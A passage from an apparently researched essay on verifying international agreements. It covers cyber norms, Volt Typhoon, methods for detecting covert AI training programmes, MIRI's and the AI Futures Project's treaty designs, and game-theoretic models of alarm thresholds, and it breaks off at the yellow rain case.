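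American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with hacking for China's Ministry of State Security from 2006 to 2018. According to the indictment, from about 2014 they broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach the clients. If that is right, the thefts continued through the months when FireEye's count was lowest. Break-ins that reach many networks through one supplier would also be easy to undercount.

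China denied the charges. Both men were in China, so no American court could test the evidence. The timing is also ambiguous, because by 2018 the two countries were in a trade war. China had less reason to protect good relations, and Washington was citing Chinese theft of technology as one justification for its tariffs. China may have complied for a while and then resumed the theft, or it may have moved the work to more skilful hackers without ever stopping.

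### The eleven UN norms

Two months before the Obama–Xi announcement, the UN published a report by experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia. They recommended eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Eight describe actions states should take, such as protecting their own infrastructure, securing supply chains or helping another state that is under attack. The other three are restraints. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, should not harm another country's emergency response teams or use their own for attacks, and should not attack critical infrastructure.

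The infrastructure norm covers activity that "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service to the public, but only if this violates the state's obligations under international law. The experts added that norms do not prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. Governments disagree about what international law forbids. France considers that an intrusion alone can violate a country's sovereignty, while Britain does not recognise a specific rule to that effect.

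UN members reaffirmed the norms in July 2025, when a working group open to all of them finished its work. The *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) still describes the norms as voluntary and says they help states assess one another's conduct. It does not create a body to investigate incidents. The group's permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, held its first full session from 20 to 24 July 2026, and its specialist groups are due to first meet on 7 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

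The new UN Global Mechanism inherited a dispute between Russia, which wants legally binding agreements, and governments that want to carry out the existing norms first. Russia pressed its case at the July session, as NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reported. Any state can block a decision, because the body works by consensus. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) expects practical results at most, such as a working directory of officials to call in a crisis. The directory would resemble the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed in 2026. The paper also reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, many of them network operators and researchers. Such organisations often find the evidence of an intrusion.

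### Volt Typhoon

The hacking group Volt Typhoon has been a difficult test of the infrastructure norm. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint warning by the US cyber defence agency, the NSA and the FBI, described Chinese state hackers inside American communications, energy, transport and water networks. The hackers had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. They mostly used stolen passwords and the network administrators' own tools, which made them look like ordinary staff, and they deleted selected logs.

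Spying and preparing an attack both require access, so the agencies had to infer the hackers' purpose from their behaviour. After breaking in, the hackers studied the network and then did very little except return over the years to steal fresh passwords, which made little sense as espionage. In one case they had reached a control system and could have moved to another. The agencies concluded with "high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services in a crisis or war.

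However, Volt Typhoon had caused no disruption by April 2025, according to Cyber Daily's *China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity* (2025). On a plain reading, the infrastructure norm prohibits damage but not preparation for it, so China could spend years able to cut off an American city's water without violating the norm. The violation would begin when someone gave the order, and there might then be only minutes to respond.

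A stricter norm could forbid the access itself, so that a violation would occur much earlier. But it would also forbid much ordinary spying, which no major power has offered to give up. The United States may not want such a rule. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American forces had placed potentially disabling software in Russia's power grid, though President Trump denied the story.

At a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Most of the American delegation took the indirect remarks as a tacit admission, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Schneier quotes in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* reports that Chinese officials had previously blamed a criminal group. The hint may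 have been deliberate, since a threat to infrastructure cannot deter anyone who does not know about it.

### What the norms achieve without verification

Agreed wording makes it easier for governments to object together. In December 2018 the United States could accuse China of breaking a specific promise, and Britain, Australia and other allies issued their own condemnations. Agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain joined the Volt Typhoon warning. An accused government can still deny everything, but it has more trouble presenting the matter as a dispute with one rival.

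The norms probably also make an open breach somewhat more damaging to the state that commits it. China denied responsibility for Volt Typhoon for years, which suggests that it expected an admission to do some harm. This is weak evidence, though, because states concealed their hacking long before 2015 and have practical reasons to do so.

Nobody has shown that the norms reduce attacks. In December 2015, five months after the UN published the experts' report, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States did not charge Russian military intelligence officers over the attack until October 2020. Russia, whose representative was one of the 20 experts, denies responsibility. The great powers have so far not shut down each other's power grids, but fear of retaliation alone could explain that.

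An AI agreement that banned only harmful uses would have the same gap as the infrastructure norm. A government could build and position a system to disable its rival's defences, and it would not violate the agreement until it used the system.

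## Looking for a hidden AI programme and what the search costs

If an agreement limits what AI states may build, and not only how they may use it, each side has to search for work that the other may be hiding. Satellites can photograph the industrial site needed to train a leading AI model, but research into better training methods is harder to detect because it may take only a few people and a rack of chips. Closer searches also expose lawful secrets to inspectors.

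### What a large programme leaves to be seen

AI companies train leading models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which need electricity, cooling, fast network links and a building. Analysts often count these chips in H100 equivalents, after a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. The table is based on the assumption that an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

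| H100 chips | Power | Time for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |
| 500 | 0.7 megawatts | 2 months | 16 years |
| 5,000 | 7 megawatts | 6 days | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

The largest of these clusters uses as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, so it is hard to overlook. The cluster of 500 chips uses only about as much as a large office building, yet it could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement in two months. A lower limit on training compute therefore requires a search that can find much smaller clusters.

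The chips also come from very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Nvidia designs most AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore count most new chips as they leave the factory. China is building its own supply chain, so this advantage may shrink.

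A programme also needs people. MIRI's draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They can talk, and others may notice if they fall silent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and guessed from this that the United States was working on an atomic bomb.

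Research into better algorithms is much less visible. MIRI's team cites early evidence that about two thirds of recent algorithmic innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A search for chips will also miss copies of a finished model.

### Ten ways to look

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and sorts them by whose cooperation each one needs. A government can use *national technical means* without the suspected country's permission. Other methods require access to that country's sites, and the rest require chip makers to build monitoring into their products. The last column of the table is an inference from how each method works.

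| Cooperation needed | Method | What it can show | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Satellite and infrared images | Data centres and chip factories | During construction and use |
| None | Energy monitoring | Unexplained demand for power | During use |
| None | Customs data | Chips and equipment crossing borders | Before training, if analysts look promptly |
| None | Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | Before training, if analysts look promptly |
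| None | Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and the purpose of the work | At any time |
| Access | Data centre inspections | Numbers of chips and logs of their activity | Afterwards, unless inspectors stay on site |
| Access | Chip factory inspections | How many chips exist | During production |
| Access | Inspections of AI developers | Code, documents and what staff say | Mostly afterwards |
| Hardware | Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | Continuously |
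| Hardware | Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses of a chip | During use |

A cluster of 5,000 chips could start and finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP between two monthly visits. Inspectors who live at the site might catch the run under way, but visiting inspectors would have to find it in the logs, which they could do only if the logs had been kept and not falsified.

Most of these methods have worked in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares satellite images with what governments declare, and puts tamper-evident seals on nuclear material. The 1991 nuclear treaty START I provided for continuous monitoring of certain facilities. Economists have checked China's growth figures against its electricity use. In the United States, three whistleblowers helped expose misuse of customers' money by the bank Merrill Lynch and shared awards of $83 million.

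The precedent for chip-based reporting is weaker. Nvidia once sold graphics cards that slowed down when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had defeated the restriction by 2022, and a government would have far greater resources than the miners had.

Wasil and colleagues want warning signs to be early and reliable. They accept that every method has gaps and hope that combining several will cover those gaps. If three methods each had a 40% chance of exposing a programme, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 78%. Real failures are probably related, since a government careful enough to avoid one method will have thought about the others, and the combined chance would then be lower.

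### Following the chips and accounting for their time

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the violator is a well-resourced state. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because better techniques increasingly let developers spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Later, they could verify roughly where a chip is by timing its response to signals from servers in known places. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds.

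Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest *compute accounting*, in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors check the register and then work out whether the unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden run. A centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 0.8% of the total, so the centre would have to account for more than 99% of its chip-hours to rule one out. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have to account for just over a fifth.

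Inspectors could check such a register by rerunning a small part of the declared work and comparing the results. If a register contains 300 false entries and inspectors rerun a random 1% of all entries, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. But both countries would have to trust that the computers doing the checking would not leak the work, which Scher and Thiergart say would be very difficult to achieve.

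Another proposal would limit the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, while answering users' questions in text requires far less. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Such a group could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to install and watch the equipment, but they would not have to read any code.

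In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the great majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. Physical access can often replace the missing technology, which makes an early agreement possible but more intrusive. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are among the few methods that need little new technology, and they can reveal the purpose of the work, which cannot be learned from the chips.

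### What inspectors learn besides compliance

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided assurance, but they would also have let each side spy on the other. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the episode to introduce political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's theory of why arms control is rare. In their theory, a state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war.

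An extension of the prisoner's dilemma shows how this can prevent a deal that both sides want. Suppose the chance of catching a cheat in time rises in proportion to access, from zero with no access to certainty with full access. A cheat gets 4 if it is not caught and 1 if it is, while complying is worth 3, so a one-third chance of detection is enough to make complying at least as good. But access also means each side loses some secrets, whether or not anyone cheats. A state will accept access only if 3 minus that loss is more than the 1 it would get from an open race.

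| Cost of full access | Payoff from undetected cheating | Access needed to deter cheating | Most access a state would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 8 | 4 | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 10 | 78% | 50% |

An agreement is possible only in the first row. In the second, the secrets are too valuable to expose. In the third, cheating brings such a large advantage that deterring it requires more access than either side will grant. This may be the situation for AI if a lead is decisive.

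The drawbacks of giving inspectors access depend partly on the technology. Daley summarises work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on two features that make a technology hard to control. One is that outsiders cannot easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and the other is that the two are deeply mixed in the same places. A missile silo has one use, stays in one place and is visible in satellite photographs. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and the surrounding plant may hold valuable commercial secrets.

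Data centres fall between the two. They are as large and immobile as silos, but the same cluster may serve a chatbot's customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. To check a training run, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and what work they are doing. Daley points out that from the answers, inspectors could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support the armed forces.

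Better tools for analysing data can get more assurance out of less access, but Daley warns that they can also get more secrets out of it. Even a series of bare confirmations that a company kept to the limit might reveal the timing of its experiments, especially to someone who also has satellite images, power data and job advertisements. In the first row of the table, if new tools double the chance of detection at any level of access, one sixth of full access is enough to deter cheating. But if the tools also make full access four times as damaging, each side will accept at most an eighth, so they can no longer reach a deal.

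A state that fears spying may release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then cite that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first state fear spying even more. Daley offers no case in which better sensors caused an agreement to fail. In the best-known example, satellites instead helped make the nuclear arms agreements of 1972 possible, because each side could count the other's missile silos without entering them. But satellites cannot detect what a chip is doing, so they would help much less with a limit on training.

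Daley's remedy is *filterability*, which means designing the monitoring to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and to let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected and kept. Engineers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Daley calls it "conjecture" that this would work against a hostile government, but researchers can test it before any negotiation starts. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise expects early research to lower both the costs and the security concerns.

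### MIRI's design

MIRI's draft would require some of the most intrusive inspections in the history of arms control. MIRI's team believes governments would accept these inspections if they also came to believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. For such governments, losing some secrets would matter little compared with that danger.

The plan for chips has three parts. First, inspectors would locate existing chips using suppliers' records, power use, satellite images, site visits and informants, and start monitoring them. Second, they would watch the factories with cameras and count components at each stage to make sure every new chip reached a declared data centre. Third, they would verify what the chips do. The simplest way is to switch the chips off and check that they draw no power, but then nobody can use them. Secure devices on the chips could check their work while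 they stay in use, but nobody has finished developing these devices.

Some chips would escape the count, and one member of the MIRI team guesses that they would be equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s. At the rate assumed above, even 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, so chip tracking alone would not enforce the draft's limit, but it would keep hidden runs from growing much larger. The number of hidden chips should also fall over time, because they wear out and would be hard to replace.

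The draft therefore restricts research as well, so that a hidden cluster stays far short of what a dangerous model needs. *Restricted research* would include anything that makes AI more capable or more efficient, or that undermines verification. Inspectors could interview researchers and place auditors inside companies that used to do such work. As a precedent, every American nuclear power plant has at least two resident government inspectors. Developers would also have to submit their code for any training run above 10²² FLOP, and inspectors would check that it used only methods on an approved list. The list makes inspection easier because inspectors need to recognise only the permitted methods, rather than every dangerous one.

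The ban on restricted research is the least developed part of the design. MIRI's team says it has neither a precise definition of restricted research nor a settled way to verify the ban. It is optimistic mainly because few people do this research. One team member guesses that algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped. That argument weakens as companies hand more of their research to AI systems, which can't be monitored through interviews or conference attendance. The team gives this shift as a main reason to reach an agreement early.

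### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a different design on 9 July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Its best-known earlier work, *AI 2027*, forecast how superintelligence might arrive within a few years. The new scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends a course of action the group calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States makes consistently wise decisions, while China and everyone else behave as the writers think they would. The United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

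According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, the deal would work as follows:

1. The United States and China declare their computing infrastructure and take joint control of the supply of new chips. Factories may sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send auditors to check.
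2. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit.
3. Everyone pauses new training. Data centres may go on running existing models, and monitoring equipment checks that they do nothing else.
4. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency". Companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but they do not publish the models' weights, the numbers that training produces, because a hidden programme could use them.
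5. Both countries raise a limit on capability at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they pause again, at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

The AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander wrote that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. The cost is small by the industry's standards. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and the added cost of each new data centre at 0.1% to 1%. They also reported that the group gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance.

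Under Plan A, every company would publish its research, so a foreign inspector couldn't steal it. This removes one of the secrets that Daley worries about, although military work and customers' data would still need protection. The burden would fall mostly on the leading companies and on the United States, which would give away much of its lead. Kokotajlo's group expects the leading companies to oppose the plan strongly.

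The plan's most drastic proposal concerns a collapse of the deal. Because training continues, the world would have far more chips when the deal ended than when it began, and a new race would be faster. The scenario therefore proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*. China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's chips are within easy reach of its rival's forces. If the deal dissolves, America and Canada move to seize the Chinese centres, and China destroys its chips to keep them out of American hands. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia. Coe and Vaynman treat exposure to attack as an unwanted result of transparency, but Plan A would create it on purpose.

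### The estimate for a covert programme

The scenario includes a branch in which China tries to build advanced AI in secret. To win, the programme must both stay hidden and progress fast enough, and the scenario puts the chance of that at "less than 10%", in a passage that a reader quotes in a comment to the AI Futures Project. Two unrelated chances of 30% would give 9%, for example, but if either rose to 50%, the result would be 15%. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

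- **The first count finds nearly everything.** In this branch, the hidden programme has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, out of about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.
- **Progress depends mainly on compute.** About half of the world's chips would be doing AI research and development, roughly 200 times as many as the hidden programme has. The group calculates that the programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
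- **Nobody discovers a method that needs far fewer chips.** Under open research, a hidden programme would learn of such a discovery as soon as everyone else did. The plan therefore steers companies towards progress that comes from more compute, and lets governments ban dangerous methods.
- **The weights of leading models stay secret.** In the scenario's default forecast, only two months separate AI that outperforms top experts from superintelligence, so a stolen model could save years of work.
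- **Detection improves.** The group expects AI to produce reliable lie detectors and audits that protect privacy. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists both among the technologies that still need development.

The group presents the figure as tentative. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert programmes and remain substantially uncertain. The chip count is the best supported of these assumptions, because sales records and power use provide evidence for it. The assumption about methods is the weakest. One reader, replying to the announcement, wrote that new kinds of hardware could make computing vastly more efficient by the 2030s. The reader's numbers are speculative, but even a much smaller improvement would make a hidden cluster more dangerous.

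Critics on LessWrong want to restrict the publication of AI research so that an efficient new method would not reach every hidden programme at once. Others replied that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the method, each could use it in secret and neither could be sure that the other was not doing so. Publishing the research would help more potential cheats but make surprises less likely. The safer policy depends on whether small hidden programmes or the two governments are the greater threat.

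A low chance of victory also does not prove the scenario's conclusion that cheating is a bad bet. With the payoffs used above (3 for complying and 1 for failed cheating), a 10% chance of victory is worth taking only if victory is worth more than 21. But a state whose secret programme fails without being found loses little. Another reader observed that China would gain from the deal even if its secret programme failed, because the deal would slow America down. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on the chance of being caught, which the combined figure of 10% does not show separately.

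The same hidden chips would matter differently under MIRI's plan. Plan A lets lawful AI development advance, so a small covert programme falls further behind each year. Under MIRI's long halt, the covert programme might overtake the lawful frontier. On the other hand, a secretly built superior AI would have many more data centres and robots to try to take over under Plan A than under a halt.

### Objections to the rest of Plan A

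In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder because, if the deal collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried Plan A. Davidson adds that published but forbidden algorithms would increase this danger, an overhang like the one under a cap on perplexity. Destroying the chips would not remove that knowledge. This problem counts less against the plan for someone who already expects an uncontrolled race to end in disaster, and so has little to lose from a faster one, than for someone who puts the risk at 10%.

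The destruction scheme also needs countries willing to host it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the scenario treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as countries with their own interests. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which control parts of the chip supply chain, would likewise bargain over their own security and income. Friedman also doubts that making data centres vulnerable would make the deal stable.

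Ordinary users of AI might also lose privacy. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, notes that inspectors could read most of what passes through AI systems when nearly all business and politics relies on them. The plan would exempt some chips by letting companies keep no record of what customers ask, but the full exemption would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents, while as many as 100 billion would not have it. A member of the Plan A team replied that the plan would still work with a much larger exempt share. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander rejects the comparison with an Orwellian state. Tracking where chips are is a modest measure, but the objection is much stronger against monitoring what people do with them.

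The same essay puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that China would accept such an intrusive deal to avoid a defeat it does not expect. The Plan A team agreed that a lead that short would weaken its own argument, but pointed out that a closer race would give the United States more reason to sign.

The essay's most serious objection concerns the evidence that would set off the destruction. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that its rival can detect one. Evidence of a dangerous AI project would more likely be a judgement by experts who often disagree. The scenario gives no procedure for settling such disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release, American regulators want to ban the method, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi gives way. The team replied that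 it had left the rules loose on purpose, that it would welcome a better structure, and that even this arrangement would be better than none.

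## Setting the alarm when evidence is doubtful

A search for a hidden AI programme will mostly produce hints, such as a building that uses more power than its owner declared or an unexplained gap in a data centre's register. Each government has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it stops complying. If it reacts to weak hints, false alarms will end a good agreement, but if it waits for proof, its rival can cheat with little risk. Game theory gives exact answers for simple cases, but the choice is much harder when nobody knows how reliable the alarm is, as in the disputes over "yellow rain", Iraqi weapons and nuclear tests.

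### When a threat survives false alarms

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma once a year. Each gets R = 3 when both comply and P = 1 when both race, and a lone violator gets T = 4. At the end of each year both see the same public signal, either an alarm or silence. The alarm sounds with probability p if one of them cheated and with probability q if both complied. After the first alarm, both race for ever. A payoff next year is worth δ times the same payoff now. This *discount factor* is below 1 because governments are impatient and the agreement may end for other reasons.

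Let V be the total value, counted from today, of an agreement still in force, and W the total value of racing for ever, which is P/(1 − δ). A party that cheats for one year gains T − R immediately. It also raises the chance of an alarm from q to p, and an alarm costs it V − W from the next year on. Cheating therefore does not pay if

T − R ≤ δ(p − q)(V − W)

False alarms reduce V. An agreement in force pays R this year and survives into the next with probability 1 − q, so V = R + δ[(1 − q)V + qW]. Solving this for V and substituting gives

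T − R ≤ δ(p − q)(R − P) / (1 − δ(1 − q))

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the chance of a false alarm is 5% a year. The left side is 1. If the chance of detection is 30%, the right side is 0.9 × 0.25 × 2 ÷ 0.145, or 3.10, so the threat deters. If the chance is 10%, the right side is 0.62 and a party gains by cheating. The two sides are equal when the chance of detection is about 13%.

False alarms also hurt two parties that never cheat. If the false alarm rate is 5% a year, their agreement has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, and its average value to each party falls from 3 to about 2.38. Dasdan proved the equivalent condition for an alarm that never sounds falsely. With the same payoffs, such an alarm would need to catch only 6% of violations a year.

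A designer can usually trade false alarms for missed violations, or the reverse, by changing how much evidence triggers an alarm. The next table shows this trade-off for a single monitoring system, assuming that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve with a somewhat higher average when somebody cheats.

| Evidence needed for an alarm | False alarms a year | Detection a year | Largest gain from cheating that it deters | Average payoff from complying |
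|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 20% | 61% | 2.6 | 1.71 |
| Some | 5% | 30% | 3.1 | 2.38 |
| A lot | 1% | 11% | 1.7 | 2.83 |
| Near proof | 0.2% | 4% | 0.7 | 2.96 |

Since cheating gains 1 here, the alarm that requires a lot of evidence is the best of the four. It misses a violation in eight years out of nine, but it still deters cheating and rarely ends the agreement by mistake. The most sensitive alarm catches far more violations but leaves every party worse off. If cheating gained 2, the parties would have to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, which would lower each one's payoff by another 0.45 a year. No setting in the table would deter cheating that gained 4. An advantage in AI that looks decisive therefore pushes the parties towards a more sensitive alarm, and there may be no alarm that deters them from seeking it.

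In practice nobody knows p, because a government cannot count the violations it has missed. A cautious designer would choose a setting with some margin for error.

### Suspending the agreement for a fixed time

Racing for ever after one alarm wastes a lot. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a less wasteful threat in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, firms in a cartel promise to limit their output, but each firm sees only the market price and not what the others produce. A low price may mean that somebody cheated or that customers bought less. Whenever the price drops below a set level, all the firms abandon their limits for a fixed number of periods and then resume them.

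The same idea works for the arms agreement. If an alarm leads to N years of racing, the condition becomes

T − R ≤ δ(p − q)(1 − δᴺ)(R − P) / (1 − δ + δq(1 − δᴺ))

With 30% detection and 5% false alarms, the right side is 0.79 for a two-year suspension, which is too low, and 1.09 for a three-year suspension, which is high enough. The average payoff from complying rises from 2.38 to 2.78.

When the threat of a price war works, no firm cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand, and the firms know it. They must fight it anyway, because if they excused low prices, cheating would be profitable. In a 1983 study of a cartel of American railways that carried grain east from Chicago in the 1880s, Porter found real price wars that fit this pattern. Two governments would likewise have to suspend their agreement after an alarm that both privately considered false, which a president would probably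 find hard to explain to voters.

The calculation also assumes that the parties can go back to where they were. After three years of racing on AI, both sides would keep what they had learned, and one of them might already have built the system the agreement was meant to prevent.

The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied this kind of model to arms races in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). Each state knows its rival's arsenal only from imperfect intelligence estimates. If it matches every apparent increase, an error can start an arms race, because the rival sees a real increase and responds. If it never responds, it invites cheating. It does better to respond only when the estimate exceeds the agreed level by a margin based on how large its errors tend to be.

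In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), they and Peter Barsoom later warned that states keep most of their agreements partly because most of those agreements require little of them. T − R in the formula is then small, so even a poor alarm is enough. A halt to the most profitable AI research would require far more.

### When only one side sees the alarm

All this depends on both sides seeing the same alarm. But much of the evidence about a covert programme would come from spies and intercepted messages, which each government would keep secret. Suppose each government has its own alarm, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, and the two alarms err independently. In a year when both comply, there is a 9.5% chance that exactly one alarm sounds and a 0.25% chance that both do. Nearly every false alarm would therefore convince one government of a breach,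 and the other would not know why its partner had left the agreement.

A private alarm also weakens the threat to start racing. If the agreement works, B is complying, and A knows that B has good reason to. When the alarm sounds, A should therefore conclude that it is false and keep complying, since acting on it would only start a race. But B can foresee this, so it has little reason to comply. A public alarm avoids the problem because each side expects the other to start racing when it sounds, so racing is the sensible response.

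*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways theorists have found round this. Some let the players talk to each other, and some assume that the private signals are almost perfect. Others have the players watch for a long time before they judge, and signal to each other through their actions. "Belief-free" strategies make a player equally willing to comply or cheat whatever the other has seen, so it never has to guess what that was. These strategies require players to randomise in exact proportions, which governments do not do.

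Talking is the most practical of these. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where each could confidentially raise doubts about the other's compliance with their missile agreements. A government that describes its evidence there turns a private signal into a shared one, though it may lose the source of that evidence.

### Letting evidence accumulate

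An alarm with a fixed yearly chance of error will eventually sound falsely. Capitaine and colleagues avoid this with a test that adds up evidence over the whole life of an agreement and caps the total chance of a false alarm.

As a simplified example, suppose an agreement lets data centre operators switch off their monitoring equipment for repairs on a random 10% of days, and a cheating operator switches it off on 20%. The inspector starts with a score of 1. Each day the equipment is off doubles the score, because such a day is twice as likely under cheating (20% against 10%). Each day it is on multiplies the score by 8/9, because such a day is slightly less likely under cheating (80% against 90%). If the operator is honest, these changes cancel out on average, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the agreement lasts. If the operator cheats, the score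 typically reaches 20 in about ten weeks.

Small violations take much longer to detect. Switching the equipment off on 11% of days would typically go undetected for about 15 years, even against a test designed for that exact rate. Capitaine and colleagues' own test does not need the rate in advance, because it estimates the rate as the record grows.

They prove that their test can support cooperation if the players are patient enough, and slower detection requires more patience. With the payoffs and discount factor used above and a 5% cap on false alarms, detection can take roughly nine years on average and still meet their condition. The proof covers only cheats who violate the rule at a steady rate, and one who varies the rate could exploit the test's long memory. In the example, a year of honest operation lowers the score enough to delay the alarm by about ten months once violations begin.

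Capitaine and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that divides time into blocks and judges each block on its own record. This works against any pattern of cheating, because good behaviour in earlier blocks doesn't count in later ones. But each block adds a new chance of a false alarm, so the total chance is no longer capped. With a 0.5% false-alarm chance each quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches 50% after about 35 years. An inspectorate could run both tests side by side, but it would have to accept the false alarms of both.

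In the model, each player sees everything the others do, but not the randomising behind it. This is much more like checking the logs of a declared data centre than searching for a secret one, where the forbidden acts themselves are hidden.

### How far to believe one alarm

A government that receives an alarm also needs to judge how likely it is that a violation took place. It can calculate this with Bayes' rule from how likely a violation seemed beforehand, how often the alarm sounds when there is a violation, and how often it sounds when there is none.

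Suppose 5% of cases involve a violation, and the alarm sounds in 60% of those and in 5% of innocent cases. Out of 10,000 cases, 500 involve a violation, and the alarm sounds in 300 of them. It also sounds in 475 of the 9,500 innocent cases. So when the alarm sounds, the chance of a violation is 300 in 775, or 39%. Although the alarm is right in the large majority of cases, most alarms are false because most suspects are innocent.

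A second alarm with the same error rates, from an unrelated source, would sound in 180 of the 300 guilty cases and about 24 of the 475 innocent ones. The probability rises to 88%. The calculation fails if the signals share a source:

| Second alarm | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 88% |
| Half the time it merely repeats the first | 49% |
| Always repeats the first | 39% |

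Monitoring more sites also produces more false alarms. If inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year, they should expect ten a year. If there is also one real violation, which they have a 60% chance of detecting, only about one alarm in 18 is real. To hold the chance of even one false alarm to 5% a year, they would have to cut each site's false alarm rate to about one in 20,000.

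### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using poisons made by moulds as weapons in South-East Asia. The US government extended the charge to Afghanistan and attributed more than 10,000 deaths to chemical and toxin attacks. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill. An American laboratory had found mould toxins in a leaf and stem from Cambodia. If the charge was true, the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

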